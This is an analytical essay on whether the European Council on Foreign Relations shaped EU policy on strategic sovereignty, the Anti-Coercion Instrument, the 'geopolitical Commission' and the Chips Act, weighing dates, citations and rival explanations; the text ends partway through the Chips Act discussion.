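# The European Council on Foreign Relations and EU policy on strategic autonomy and technology sovereignty

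## ECFR, the language of sovereignty, and how to tell whether a think tank had influence

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) is a think tank that researches European foreign and security policy and campaigns for European governments to conduct more of it together. Mark Leonard, a British foreign policy writer who still directs it, founded it in October 2007 with a council of fifty members and start-up money from several donors, including the financier George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Since 2019 its authors have argued that the European Union (EU) must be able to withstand pressure from the United States, China and Russia in trade and technology as well as in defence. Over the same period the EU has passed one law against economic coercion and another to support chipmaking. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published an economic security strategy and, in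 June 2026, proposals for technology sovereignty. These policies clearly resemble ECFR's ideas, but it is harder to establish whether ECFR helped to produce them, and the answer may differ from one policy to the next.

ECFR's name causes confusion, but it is not an EU body and is unrelated to the European Council, the summit of the EU's heads of government. The think tank states in its entry on the British charity register, the Charity Commission's *ECFR*, that it has "no connection to the institutions of the EU". That is right as a description of its legal standing, but ECFR does have ties to those institutions, since the European Commission is one of its donors and 14 current or former commissioners sit on its council.

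### The organisation and its money

ECFR has offices in Berlin, London, Madrid, Paris, Rome, Sofia and Warsaw, an outpost in Washington and a presence in Brussels. According to its website, it has over 90 staff, as well as associated researchers in all 27 EU member states. It is spread across capitals because national governments keep most of the power over European foreign policy, so an idea with support only in Brussels makes little progress.

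The council is the more unusual asset. ECFR (2025) put the council's membership at over 350 in a March 2025 brochure, and slides by ECFR analyst Paweł Zerka (2026) still give 350. Members include 19 current or former heads of state and government, 30 foreign ministers, 39 parliamentarians and 46 business leaders. The three co-chairs are Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, Lykke Friis, who directs the Danish think tank Europa, and Norbert Röttgen, a member of the German parliament. ECFR expects council members to act as "ambassadors" for its ideas in their own networks. It gathers them at an annual meeting that it says has "the intimacy of a private club". Past speakers include Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief from 2019 to 2024, and Margrethe Vestager, who ran competition and digital policy as a European commissioner.

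An organisation with such a council will seldom struggle to get a paper to the right people. The same closeness makes influence difficult to trace, because when a minister on the council backs something ECFR has proposed, the minister may have got the idea from ECFR, or ECFR from the minister. Official lobbying records do not help much, since they would not include a conversation over dinner at a council meeting. An old entry on LobbyFacts, a site that republishes the EU's lobby register, is titled *European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR)* and lists 14 meetings with the Commission and, for 2019, a quarter of one full-time lobbying post.

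ECFR takes no collective positions. According to its *Imprint*, its publications give their authors' views and do not commit the organisation or its council members. "ECFR proposed" is therefore shorthand for what particular people proposed under its name, and two ECFR authors can disagree.

Its finances are only partly visible. The Charity Commission's *Financial history ECFR* gives the most recent figures, with income of £7.37 million and spending of £7.67 million in 2024, up from £5.00 million and £4.42 million in 2020. These figures cover only the British charity, while ECFR's *General privacy notice* lists six legal entities in five countries, headed by a Berlin association. The charity's entry in the Open Charities database, *ECFR*, lists 18 employees for 2024. Its spending that year was about £426,000 per employee, so it probably pays for a good deal of work outside its own payroll.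 Government grants to the charity fell from £1.32 million in 2020 to about £7,000 in 2023, although many governments still donate to ECFR. Their money presumably now goes through another entity or is recorded under another heading. The £7.37 million is therefore best read as an indication of ECFR's size, not as its total income.

It is even less clear who ECFR's main funders are, because the donor list in its *Our funding* gives no amounts. The list names 29 governments and public bodies, including the European Commission, the German foreign ministry and the French ministries of foreign affairs, economy and armed forces. It also names foundations such as Open Society, Stiftung Mercator and the Gates Foundation, and companies such as Nokia, Telefónica and Mercedes-Benz. Open Society supplied about a third of ECFR's income in 2017, but that figure is too old to describe its current funding.

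ECFR argues that the diversity of its donors protects its independence. Its donor list has indeed included companies with opposing interests in technology policy. Nokia and Telefónica might gain if public buyers preferred European suppliers. Amazon, Apple and Google, which might lose, were on the list in March 2025 but are no longer there. Without the amounts donated, the list is weak evidence that either group influenced ECFR.

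### Four overlapping terms

Strategic autonomy, the EU's ability to act without depending on other powers, is the oldest of the terms at issue. It began in defence. The heads of government used it in December 2013 when discussing Europe's arms industry, and the EU's Global Strategy of 2016 made it a broader ambition. Officials later extended it to trade and technology. Miró (2022) connects "open strategic autonomy", the version EU policymakers came to use, with worries about disrupted supply chains, dependence on outside countries and geopolitical risk. The word "open" was meant to reassure people who thought "strategic autonomy" sounded protectionist.

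Strategic sovereignty is ECFR's own alternative, which Leonard and his research director, Jeremy Shapiro, put forward in 2019. They argued that Europeans should decide their own policies and bargain from strength while remaining interdependent with others. Both words were already in use. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had made "European sovereignty" the theme of a 2017 speech at the Sorbonne.

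Technology sovereignty is a narrower term that means having enough control over key technologies, such as chips, cloud computing, artificial intelligence and satellites, that no foreign power can use them as leverage. "Digital sovereignty" means the same thing. Economic security means protecting an economy from dependence on a single supplier, leaks of sensitive technology, and economic coercion, in which a foreign state uses or threatens trade or investment measures to change a policy choice. Japan and the United States also use this term, which makes it easier to accept for governments that distrust talk of sovereignty.

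An example may help to separate them. Suppose a European ministry keeps its files with an American cloud company.

- An official concerned with economic security asks what happens if the service stops, and may be content with a backup contract in Canada or Japan.
- An advocate of technology sovereignty asks whether Washington could use the service as a threat, and wants enough of the technology under European control that it could not.
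- Strategic autonomy, taken strictly, requires that the EU could manage without the Americans.
- Strategic sovereignty in ECFR's sense allows the ministry to keep the contract, provided that the EU has something the Americans need as badly.

In practice, both people and institutions shift between these meanings. Fiott (2021), in *European Sovereignty*, a volume for the EU's own institute for security studies, paired sovereignty with interdependence much as ECFR had done two years earlier. Jana Puglierin, who heads ECFR's Berlin office, contributed to the volume. It shows that ECFR's people and the EU's analysts were part of the same discussion, but not who was leading it. *Beyond Autonomy*, from LSE IDEAS at the London School of Economics, treats the relation between autonomy and its neighbouring concepts as an open question. A commissioner's use of the word "sovereignty" is therefore, by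 itself, weak evidence of where the commissioner got it.

### What the EU decided, and who decided it

The Commission proposes EU laws but cannot pass them. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit, amend and adopt them. (The European Council of heads of government sets the general direction and does not legislate.) The Commission can also publish strategies on its own authority, often jointly with the EU's foreign policy chief, but these create no legal duties.

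A think tank that wants to shape a law has two good opportunities. The first comes early, when a small number of Commission officials are drafting and a well-timed paper can give them a structure to work from. The second comes later, when members of Parliament and national ministries are looking for amendments. A think tank that wants to shape a strategy usually has only the first. ECFR's network of national offices suits it to the second, which many Brussels institutes find harder to use.

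| Date | Measure | Status | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | Political guidelines | Programme | Ursula von der Leyen's plans as candidate for Commission president, with technological sovereignty among the aims |
| June 2023 | Economic security strategy | Strategy | Sorts the risks into supply chains, critical infrastructure, technology leakage and coercion |
| September 2023 | Chips Act | Law, proposed February 2022 | Supports chip research and production in the EU and provides for monitoring of supply |
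| November 2023 | Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI) | Law, proposed December 2021 | Lets the EU answer economic coercion with countermeasures |
| December 2025 | Economic security doctrine | Strategy | Sets out how the EU should use its existing economic tools together |
| June 2026 | Technology sovereignty package | Commission proposals | Aims to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers of key technologies |

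Only two of the six are enacted laws. For these, the proposal date matters more than the adoption date when judging who came first. An ECFR paper from 2022 could have affected the final wording of the ACI, but it could not have given the Commission the idea, because the Commission had already proposed it.

### Testing for influence

ECFR reports that top media outlets quote its experts more than 2,000 times a year and that its website has over a million unique visitors. These figures measure attention, which a think tank can have without changing anything. It can also change a clause in a regulation through a paper that few people read.

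A think tank can influence policy at three levels. It may supply vocabulary that officials use to describe what they are doing. It may affect the agenda, so that a problem gets official time it would otherwise have lacked. Or it may affect the design of a measure, such as who can trigger it, what counts as a breach, and which penalties are available. Success at one level does not imply success at another, since the Commission could borrow a phrase from ECFR for a policy it had already drafted, or take a mechanism from an ECFR paper and call it something else.

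Four questions apply at each level.

1. Did ECFR say it first? If a government, a business lobby or another institute had already said it in public, ECFR was at most a carrier.
2. Did it reach those who decided? Officials' participation in a working group, such as the task force that ECFR convened on economic coercion, is better evidence than a mention in the press.
3. Does the final text carry features particular to ECFR's proposal? A general resemblance is cheap, because most people who think about the same problem reach for similar remedies. An odd or specific feature is harder to explain away.
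4. Would the measure probably have come anyway?

The first three questions can be answered, at least roughly, from dates, lists of participants and texts. Answering the fourth requires knowing what the EU would have done if ECFR had not existed or had kept quiet, which nobody can observe. Suppose a think tank recommends a new trade weapon in January and the Commission proposes one in June. Three explanations can look identical from outside. The paper may have prompted the proposal. Both may have been reactions to the same threat from Washington or Beijing. Or Commission officials may have begun drafting the previous autumn and talked to the think tank's authors, in which case the paper reflects the proposal.

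Research on think tanks offers no formula for telling whether one had influence, but it helps show why this is difficult. In *Think Tanks and Policy-Making*, a survey of the field, Pautz (2020) lists influence alongside ideas, institutions, interests and power as concepts that scholars use. Interests, institutions and power are also rival explanations for a policy. A chips law might exist because carmakers were short of parts (interests), a Commission department wanted a larger role (institutions) or a large member state pressed for it (power), while the think tank's idea made little difference.

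The American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the agenda in Washington, warned that tracing a policy idea to its origin leads to an infinite regress, because someone nearly always said it earlier. He wanted to explain why an idea took hold when it did, which usually depends on events and on who is in office, neither of which a think tank controls.

Influence is also hard to attribute because ideas move between countries. Veselinovic, in *European foreign policy and think tanks*, follows strategic autonomy through three "knowledge regimes", the French, the German and the EU's own, which are distinct but help to form one another. An idea can start in a French ministry, pass through a think tank with a Paris office and arrive in Brussels looking like independent advice. ECFR would then have made a French idea acceptable to Germans or Swedes, which matters, but it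 would not have originated the policy. Four other institutes, from Rome, Warsaw, Madrid and Stockholm, published a joint case for a European global strategy in 2013, six years before ECFR's papers on sovereignty. Evidence that think tanks as a group moved the debate therefore doesn't show that ECFR did.

Officials consult experts partly to learn what to do, but Christina Boswell, writing in 2008 about EU immigration policy, pointed out that expert knowledge also lends authority to an institution and to positions it already holds. A Commission that cites a think tank may be seeking that kind of support. The think tank has good reason to go along with this, because donors like to see results, so its own account of its impact is evidence from an interested party. The same applies to the general case made in *European think tanks* (2022) by Pornschlegel and Zuleeg, who wrote from inside the European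 Policy Centre, a Brussels institute. They tie a think tank's success to useful advice and innovative concepts, which is a reasonable description of what think tanks try to do but does not show how to recognise the cases in which the advice changed policy.

The fourth question is easier to answer in parts, because a measure might have come without ECFR, but later, in a weaker form, or under a different name. Evidence on whether it would have come at all includes earlier public commitments by the Commission, demands from governments and industry, and similar laws in countries where ECFR has no presence. A change of pace after ECFR stepped in would suggest that it affected the timing. To judge ECFR's effect on the form, one can compare the measure with other proposals in circulation at the time. If several contained the same feature, ECFR's claim to it is weak. If the Commission had promised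 a measure before ECFR published anything on it, ECFR cannot have put it on the agenda, and any influence has to show in the wording or the design.

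## The case for influence: ECFR and the Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI) is the EU policy on which ECFR has the best claim to influence. ECFR proposed something similar in October 2020 and then worked on the design with officials from six governments, and the Commission cited ECFR's work when it made its own proposal. But the Commission's president had announced a new instrument a month before ECFR published the idea, so ECFR probably did more to explain the problem and prepare governments for a law that was already coming than to start the process.

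### Two academic accounts

Veselinovic makes the broader case in a 2022 chapter on think tanks and strategic autonomy, using qualitative content analysis to trace how the use of the idea changed in think tank publications and official policy documents. As strategic autonomy spread beyond defence, it became the dominant way of talking about EU foreign policy. Some think tank staff helped to produce the EU's 2016 Global Strategy, and others later spurred and moderated the debate.

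ECFR is one of many institutes in the chapter, where it appears, for example, as the organiser of a 2019 survey of how member states understood strategic autonomy. The chapter is therefore evidence about think tanks as a group. Comparing texts also cannot show where officials picked up a phrase.

The second account is about ECFR itself. *The Making of the EU's Geoeconomic ‘Bazooka’*, an article in the *Journal of Common Market Studies* titled after the ACI's nickname, uses interviews with policy insiders and content analysis to reconstruct what happened before the Commission proposed the instrument. It concludes that ECFR's task force supplied substance, helped put coercion on the agenda, and built agreement in advance among governments and companies.

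The article also contains a general theory of think tanks in EU foreign policy, in which they provide politically original ideas, convene people, and act as policy entrepreneurs, which roughly means promoting an idea until officials take it up. The author argues that these functions reinforce one another. For instance, officials in a task force can criticise an idea in private, and their criticism can make the next version easier for their governments to accept.

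Interviews can uncover conversations that left no documents, but people who gave time to a project may overrate what it achieved. Dates and texts provide a check on their accounts, and they support some of the article's claims better than others.

### What the Commission had already decided

The ACI began with a dispute over France's digital services tax, which Washington considered unfair. In 2020 the Trump administration was threatening tariffs on French cosmetics and handbags, exports worth about $1.3 billion a year. While the EU was amending its Trade Enforcement Regulation, which governs retaliation in ordinary trade disputes, the European Parliament and several governments raised the problem of coercion. On 16 September 2020 von der Leyen announced a new instrument in a letter setting out the Commission's plans.

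ECFR published its own idea the following month in *Defending Europe's Economic Sovereignty*, a collection of papers with an overview of eleven policy options, including a digital euro, a European export bank and personal sanctions on foreign officials. One option was a "collective defence instrument" that would let the Commission retaliate when another country used economic pressure against one or more member states in a way that violated their sovereignty under international law. Once the instrument existed, the EU could use it without unanimity. The EU normally needs unanimity to impose foreign policy sanctions, so a country applying pressure can prevent them by winning over just one government.

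The collective defence instrument clearly resembles the ACI. But the eleven options were wide-ranging, so one of them was likely to resemble whatever the Commission did next, and von der Leyen's letter predated the options.

ECFR may still have had an effect before September. Its task force worked on the proposals during 2020, mainly with people from government and business in Germany and France, who could have passed the idea on before publication. The Commission's account of the ACI's origins mentions the Parliament, the governments and foreign pressure, but not ECFR. Officials have some reason to credit elected politicians over a think tank, so the omission does not rule out ECFR's influence. But no published document shows ECFR putting the ACI on the agenda, so that part of the claim depends on the interviews.

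By February 2021 the Commission had gone further, promising in a joint declaration with the Parliament and the Council to propose a law by the end of the year. It had also decided that the instrument would deter or offset attempts to make the EU or its members "take or withdraw particular policy measures", allow rapid countermeasures, and comply with international law. It still had to decide exactly what would count as coercion, who would determine whether it had occurred, and which countermeasures to allow.

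ECFR's second report, *Measured Response* (Hackenbroich and Zerka, 2021), dealt with these questions and acknowledged at the outset that the Commission was already designing the instrument. Jonathan Hackenbroich headed ECFR's task force, which by then included high-level officials and business people from the Czech Republic, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. *Measured Response* took the members' views into account but did not claim to speak for them.

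The report came out on 23 June 2021. According to Table.Media's *Brussels’ instrument against coercive measures takes shape* (2021), the Commission had been seeking outside views on the instrument until the previous week. Officials therefore received a detailed design just as they finished consulting, when it could help them most. The Commission proposed the ACI on 8 December 2021, and the law entered into force on 27 December 2023.

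### How Commission officials used ECFR's work

The best written evidence that ECFR reached the people drafting the law is the Commission's impact assessment, in which staff set out the evidence and options behind the proposal. ECFR is the only think tank in the glossary, although staff misnamed it the "European Council for Foreign Relations". They also cite the June 2021 report in three places in the chapter defining the problem.

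- A full paragraph summarises the report's account of the threat, its examples and its call for a new law. The examples include Russia's ban on Polish fruit and vegetables in 2014 and Turkey's boycott of French goods.
- A passage on how the problem will develop uses the report to support the claim that Europe is at "ever greater risk".
- A footnote cites it on the rise of informal coercion, in which a government puts pressure on companies or encourages a boycott without issuing a formal order.

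Another footnote lists the six governments in the task force and describes ECFR as having been "very active" on the subject. It also summarizes the October 2020 report and lists "a type of an anti-coercion instrument" among its options. Officials thus knew of ECFR's earlier proposal and saw the resemblance themselves.

These citations support the claim that coercion is real and growing, and the general case for a law, but they do not show that officials took the ACI's design from ECFR. Before the June report appeared, the Commission had already promised to legislate, and its staff needed evidence to justify the promise. This fits Boswell's point about expertise as a source of authority. Officials also drew on academic studies and a public consultation, so ECFR was a prominent source but one of several.

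An idea that the Commission rejected is better evidence of influence on its thinking. In 2020 ECFR proposed an "EU Resilience Office", a central body that would document foreign pressure, estimate its costs, support companies and deal with foreign sanctions agencies. Commission staff considered a "Resilience Office" as one of three options for responding to coercion, alongside a new law and no change of policy, but discarded it early. The name is specific enough to make coincidence unlikely, particularly as their document also lists the office among ECFR's proposals. Hackenbroich (2022) was still asking for the office in *Tough trade*, two months after the Commission proposed the ACI.

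### ECFR's design and the final law

Commission staff used an imaginary case to explain how the instrument would work. In it, a country bans imports of European widgets to stop the EU from passing an environmental law. The EU first offers talks, and when these fail it sets a deadline. After the deadline it imposes duties on the other country's goods, worth nearly as much as the lost widget trade. The two sides then negotiate, suspend their measures for six months and finally lift them.

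The final law adds a vote by governments near the start of this process. The Commission examines a suspected case, and the Council then decides whether it amounts to coercion. If talks fail, the Commission can choose countermeasures as a last resort. The EU had never used the ACI by January 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's *The EU’s “Trade Bazooka”* (2026).

| Feature | ECFR's recommendation, June 2021 | Final regulation, 2023 |
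| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A list of practices that violate state sovereignty, with a procedure for adding others | A country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to change a policy choice of the EU or a member state |
| Who decides | Either the Council in every case, or the Commission for light measures and the Council for the most extensive | The Council decides whether there is coercion; the Commission then chooses the response, subject to a committee of member states |
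| Voting rule | Qualified majority | Qualified majority |
| Countermeasures | Tariffs and trade curbs, limits on investment and public contracts, export controls and divestment | A broad list that includes tariffs and limits on trade, services, investment and public contracts |
| Support for victims | Possible limited compensation for European sectors that suffer most from the EU's own countermeasures | The EU can seek reparation from the coercing country; no compensation fund |

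The two designs differ most in their trigger. Hackenbroich and Zerka wanted to combine certainty with flexibility. The law would list practices that violated a government's sovereignty, such as punitive tariffs. The Commission could then add other serious cases to an annex, perhaps a boycott that hurt companies across many sectors, unless the Council or the Parliament objected. The EU did not adopt this proposal, which was the most distinctive part of ECFR's *Measured response*.

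The law instead defines coercion in general terms, by what the foreign government is trying to achieve, which Crowell's *Trade Defense Instruments* (2023) describes as interference in "legitimate sovereign choices". The joint declaration of February 2021 contained the core of that definition. During the consultation, several business associations asked for a broader one that would cover pressure aimed only at companies. Commission staff refused, arguing that such pressure, however unfair, does not interfere with a government's decisions. ECFR had described the same gap and designed its annex partly to fill it.

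The law ended up closer to ECFR's advice about who should decide than the Commission's proposal had been. EUbusiness' *Anti-Coercion Instrument* (2021) describes a proposal that would "empower the Commission" to apply restrictions. Hackenbroich and Zerka had wanted governments to have more control, partly because member states, not the Commission, would have to defend the measures if another country took the case to the International Court of Justice. Governments gained the power during the negotiations to decide in the Council whether coercion had occurred.

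ECFR may have given some of them arguments for this, but they would have wanted more power anyway. *Decoding the intersection of trade and security in the EU's anti-coercion instrument* (Schaupp, 2024) found that the division of powers within the EU shaped the instrument more than external threats did. That finding explains the Council's role without assuming any influence from ECFR.

The other similarities are less informative. Qualified majority voting, which requires 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population, is the usual rule for trade policy. The countermeasures overlap heavily, as the list in *What the EU “Trade Bazooka” Actually Is* (McAuley, 2026) confirms, but the EU has a limited number of ways to put economic pressure on another country. Both designs put talks before countermeasures, as states are already expected to do under international law. A match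 on compensation would have been more informative because the idea was less obvious, but the Anti-Coercion Instrument does not provide it.

The law does share one important principle with ECFR's 2020 proposal: the whole EU responds when another country coerces a single member. Jackson and Paddeu (2025) examine the legal difficulty this creates in *‘To deter and counteract economic coercion’*. All 27 member states would carry out the countermeasures, and it is not obvious what entitles those that had suffered no injury to do so. Hackenbroich and Zerka had warned that the Commission would need to work out the legal basis meticulously. The principle is not distinctive to ECFR, however, because the EU has a common trade policy and has long retaliated as a bloc.

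### Contacts with the trade department

ECFR clearly had access to the people in charge. It presented the June 2021 report at its *Anti-Coercion Instrument* webinar, whose guests included Sabine Weyand, the most senior official in the Commission's trade department. The department had not yet published its proposal, so Weyand could still have acted on what she heard.

Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commission's executive vice-president for the economy, spoke at another ECFR event, *Europe’s answer to economic warfare*. The second half brought together the Lithuanian foreign minister, the French trade minister, a vice-chair of the Parliament's trade committee and representatives of German and Swedish business. Few organisations could assemble such a group, and many of its members had a say in the law or would be affected by it.

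Events like these do not show who was influencing whom. ECFR billed Dombrovskis as explaining how the instrument would strengthen the EU, so the Commission may have been using ECFR to win support for its own plan. A distinguished panel also does not guarantee much exchange of ideas. Steven Blockmans, who ran foreign policy research at another Brussels institute, described the city's events and receptions as "a lot of tanking but not necessarily a lot of thinking".

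Hackenbroich later joined the department, where the World Economic Forum's *Jonathan Hackenbroich* lists him as a policy officer for trade strategy. The appointment suggests that the department valued his expertise, and it brought someone who had spent years on ECFR's proposals into the Commission. But he was still writing for ECFR in February 2022, so he cannot have drafted the December 2021 proposal as an official. He could have worked on the later negotiations or on applying the law, though his job title alone does not show that he did.

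### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

The EU would probably have adopted some law against coercion even without ECFR. By June 2021 it already had an investment screening system and was working on an instrument to restrict access to public contracts. Freudlsperger and Meunier (2024), in *When Foreign Policy Becomes Trade Policy*, treat the ACI as the most controversial of a series of such measures that the EU has created since 2017 as the liberal economic order has unravelled. *The EU's Geoeconomic Turn* (Bauerle Danzman and Meunier 2024) gives a similar explanation for the whole series, arguing that external events convinced European leaders that they had to change course and that conditions inside the EU made the change possible.

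European countries and companies came under economic pressure from abroad several times in 2021. In March, after the EU imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials over human rights, H&M and Adidas products disappeared from Chinese shopping apps. In June the United States announced 25 per cent duties on $3.18 billion worth of goods from Austria, France, Italy and Spain over their digital taxes, but suspended them to allow for negotiations. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* calls China's retaliation against Lithuania that year, in a dispute over Taiwan, the immediate catalyst for the ACI. Von der Leyen had already announced the instrument in 2020, so the retaliation cannot have been its origin, but it may have helped to persuade hesitant governments.

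Governments could have interpreted these events separately, treating American tariffs as a quarrel between allies and Chinese boycotts as a problem of human rights policy. ECFR argued in 2020 that Europeans were wrong to look at American sanctions in isolation, because several countries were using the same kind of pressure and the EU needed tools that would work against any of them. The Commission reasoned the same way. By then this was a fairly common view, and academics had been writing about "weaponised interdependence" since at least 2019, but ECFR presented it to ministers and officials in a form they could use. This is a plausible kind of influence even if the law was coming anyway.

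There is little sign that ECFR sped up the Commission's proposal for the instrument. In February 2021 the Commission promised to present one by the end of the year, and it did so in December.

The remaining possibility is that ECFR made the law easier to pass, which is what *The Making of the EU's Geoeconomic ‘Bazooka’* means by building consensus in advance. The six countries in the task force have just over half of the EU's population, enough to block a law under qualified majority voting but not to pass one. They included governments with different views on trade, so private discussion could have exposed objections early. Their participation makes the claim credible, though it does not show that any government changed its position. In the later negotiations, the main dispute was still over how to establish that coercion had occurred and how to choose the response, so any consensus the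 task force built did not cover those questions.

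## The case for doubt: the geopolitical Commission, the Chips Act and economic security

Outside the ACI, the case for ECFR's influence is much weaker. ECFR was early to publish on sovereignty, technology and economic security, but governments, the Commission or other institutes had usually made the main points first. American sanctions and tariffs, Chinese industrial policy, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine also gave the EU reasons to act that were independent of any think tank's work.

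### The geopolitical Commission

When Ursula von der Leyen became Commission president in December 2019, she promised to lead a "geopolitical Commission". ECFR had been urging something similar since June, when Leonard and Shapiro edited a collection of papers on sovereignty. The first paper, *Strategic sovereignty*, begins with the Iran nuclear deal. After Donald Trump left the deal and threatened companies that traded with Iran, Total and Airbus abandoned their Iranian investments. European governments still supported the agreement, but their unity and long-term plan did not prevent the withdrawals.

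ECFR blamed the way the EU divides its work. Brussels handles most economic questions and national capitals most geopolitical ones, so nobody is responsible for noticing when another power uses trade or finance for political ends. ECFR argued that the EU therefore had to learn to "think like a geopolitical power". The collection contained 56 recommendations on economics, sanctions, artificial intelligence (AI), defence, hybrid threats (hostile acts short of war, such as cyberattacks) and international institutions. Its proposals on AI were more data sharing, more research spending, an ethical and legal framework, and better training for the public and policymakers.

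Von der Leyen published her guidelines as a candidate on 16 July 2019, about three weeks later. They include several of ECFR's ideas, but EU institutions or leaders had raised each of them before ECFR did.

| ECFR, June 2019 | Von der Leyen's guidelines, July 2019 | Earlier official version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four measures on AI | All four, in some form | Commission's AI strategy, April 2018 |
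| A larger international role for the euro | Included | Commission proposals, December 2018 |
| Majority voting on human rights positions | Majority voting as the rule in foreign policy | Commission proposal, September 2018 |
| Support for strategic technologies | "Technological sovereignty" in some critical areas | Macron's speech, September 2017; heads of government, June 2019 |
| A Strategic Sovereignty Committee in the Commission | Not included | Commission directorate for external relations, 2018 |
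| A Financial Sanctions Enforcement Office | Not included | None |

The match on AI is unremarkable because the Commission's 2018 strategy already covered investment, data, skills and an ethical and legal framework. The two proposals for new offices were more distinctive, and von der Leyen left both out.

In her guidelines, *A Union that strives for more*, von der Leyen (2019) also named her sources as her discussions with the political groups in the European Parliament and the Strategic Agenda of the heads of government. The leaders adopted that agenda, which called for Europe to be "digitally sovereign", on 20 June. The main economic paper in ECFR's collection, *Redefining Europe’s Economic Sovereignty* (Leonard, Pisani-Ferry and colleagues, 2019), came out five days later. Von der Leyen needed votes in Parliament, which gave her good reason to credit politicians, so her list may be incomplete.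 But her guidelines do not contain the words "geopolitical", "strategic autonomy" or "strategic sovereignty", which one would expect if ECFR's report had made a strong impression.

*The Geopolitical Commission* (Gstöhl 2020) points out that the term "geopolitics" did not appear in the EU's 2016 Global Strategy. ECFR used "geopolitical power" in June 2019, before von der Leyen adopted the phrase "geopolitical Commission" that autumn, so the timing is more consistent with ECFR influence in this case.

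The thinking behind the word "geopolitical" was older, though. Macron had made digital technology one of his six areas of European sovereignty in 2017, according to Agence Europe's *The days of France making proposals in Europe are back*. Von der Leyen's predecessor, Jean-Claude Juncker, called his 2018 State of the Union address "The Hour of European Sovereignty". The German institute SWP examined both sovereignty and autonomy in *European Strategic Autonomy* (2019), three months before ECFR's collection. The European Parliament's *EU strategic autonomy 2013-2023* dates strategic autonomy's shift from defence towards wider geopolitical concerns to 2017, the year Trump took office. In *From a political to a politicised Commission?*, Blockmans and Gros linked von der Leyen's slogan to Trump's protectionism and a more assertive China.

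One organisational change does resemble an ECFR proposal. ECFR wanted a committee that would bring the commissioners for competition, economics and research together with those for foreign policy, supported by permanent staff. Von der Leyen created a Group for External Coordination, which meets weekly to settle the Commission's position on international matters and connect it with internal policy. But its members are officials who prepare decisions for the commissioners, not the commissioners themselves. The group also built on earlier work, since Juncker had set up a directorate for external relations in the Commission's central secretariat in 2018. Baracani and Kassim, in *The ‘Geopolitical Commission’*, quote another scholar's view that the Commission was trying to recover a role it had lost in 2010, when the EU created a separate diplomatic service. If so, the Commission had its own reason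 to make the change, without ECFR's suggestion.

Baracani and Kassim attribute the geopolitical Commission to Juncker's legacy, von der Leyen's leadership, a run of crises and the room that other EU leaders gave her. They do not mention ECFR, but this is only weak evidence against its influence, because their article is about the EU's institutions and would probably have left out a think tank that had helped with the initial wording. Their account is stronger evidence against ECFR's influence on what came afterwards, because von der Leyen's plans for Europe's place in the world were fairly conventional in 2019 and grew after the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. Håkansson agrees in *Von der Leyen's Geopolitical Commission* that both events strongly influenced the Commission's policies.

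ECFR can reply that its report reached the relevant officials. The launch programme in ECFR's *Can Europe’s new leadership deliver on strategic sovereignty?* lists the most senior official in the EU's diplomatic service, the head of the Commission's in-house think tank, Germany's ambassador to the EU, and the directors of policy planning at the Czech and Spanish foreign ministries. ECFR had produced the report "in cooperation with" foreign ministries, the diplomatic service and Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute.

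That cooperation gave ECFR access, but it also makes credit harder to assign, because some of the ideas may have come from the officials. On economics, ECFR shares the credit with Bruegel, since only two of the paper's five authors, Leonard and Shapiro, worked at ECFR. Bruegel (2019) then promoted the same analysis in a memo to the EU's next foreign policy chief.

Leonard himself wrote as though the argument still had to be won. His *The makings of a ‘geopolitical’ European Commission* (2019), published in The Strategist two days before von der Leyen took office, set her seven tests. At least four of them repeated proposals from June: countermeasures against American financial sanctions, a competition policy that dealt with unfair foreign rivals, a much stronger cyber agency, and a wider role abroad for Europe's public development banks.

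ECFR's preferred term, "strategic sovereignty", spread a little. Nicole Koenig, an analyst at another think tank, urged the Commission to offer "a vision of strategic sovereignty" in IWM's *The ‘Geopolitical’ European Commission and its Pitfalls* (2019). But the EU settled on "open strategic autonomy". ECFR had advised against "strategic autonomy" because many governments heard it as anti-American. Officials added "open" to address that problem, so they may have taken ECFR's warning seriously even though they did not adopt its term.

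### The Chips Act

The origins of the Chips Act are more obvious. Carmakers had to slow production when chips ran short during the pandemic. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market and a former technology executive, campaigned for advanced chip factories in Europe. A large group of member states signed a declaration in December 2020 promising to invest in chips together, and in March 2021 the Commission set a target of a fifth of world production by 2030. Von der Leyen announced the law that September, and the Commission proposed it in February 2022.

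American subsidies were another cause. *The EU's Geoeconomic Turn* describes the EU's new industrial policies, including the Chips Act, partly as competitive responses to those of the United States. Congress did not pass its own chips law until late July 2022, more than five months after the Commission's proposal, but it had been debating some $52 billion in subsidies since 2021, so European governments could anticipate them.

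In July 2020 ECFR published a collection of essays on digital sovereignty, which argued that the EU could not settle for writing rules for other countries' technology and had to become a technological power itself. The essays came before the member states' declaration and the Chips Act, but after the Commission had taken an interest in the subject. Von der Leyen had made technological sovereignty part of the internal market job in autumn 2019, before Breton took it on, and in *Von der Leyen Commission’s major projects* Agence Europe already expected the term to be one of her keywords.

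Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company and an ECFR donor, also published its own edition of the essays, with a preface by its chairman, José María Álvarez-Pallete. European telecoms companies had long complained that American platforms profited from networks they did not pay for, so Telefónica had its own reasons to like the argument. In 2020, policymakers could hear the case for digital sovereignty from both ECFR and a large company with lobbyists. This does not make the essays wrong or show that Telefónica shaped them.

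A better argument for ECFR is that in 2019 it proposed an EU task force to identify the strategic industries of the future and recommend exceptions to state aid rules, which limit how much governments can subsidise companies. The Chips Act works mainly by letting governments subsidise chip factories more freely. But France and Germany had called for looser state aid and competition rules in a joint manifesto in February 2019, four months before ECFR's report. They were also the governments likely to spend the most.

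The Chips Act's legal mechanism came from existing EU practice. Bruegel's *From strategy to doctrine* (2025) describes the Act as a more lenient, sector-specific version of the Important Projects of Common European Interest, under which governments can jointly subsidise large projects in new technologies. The main difference is that the Act also permits aid for factories whose technology is new to the EU but not to the world. The Commission had already approved a joint microelectronics project under the older scheme in December 2018. Bruegel adds that such projects emerge from heavy bargaining between governments and large companies, which leaves little room for a think tank to influence them.

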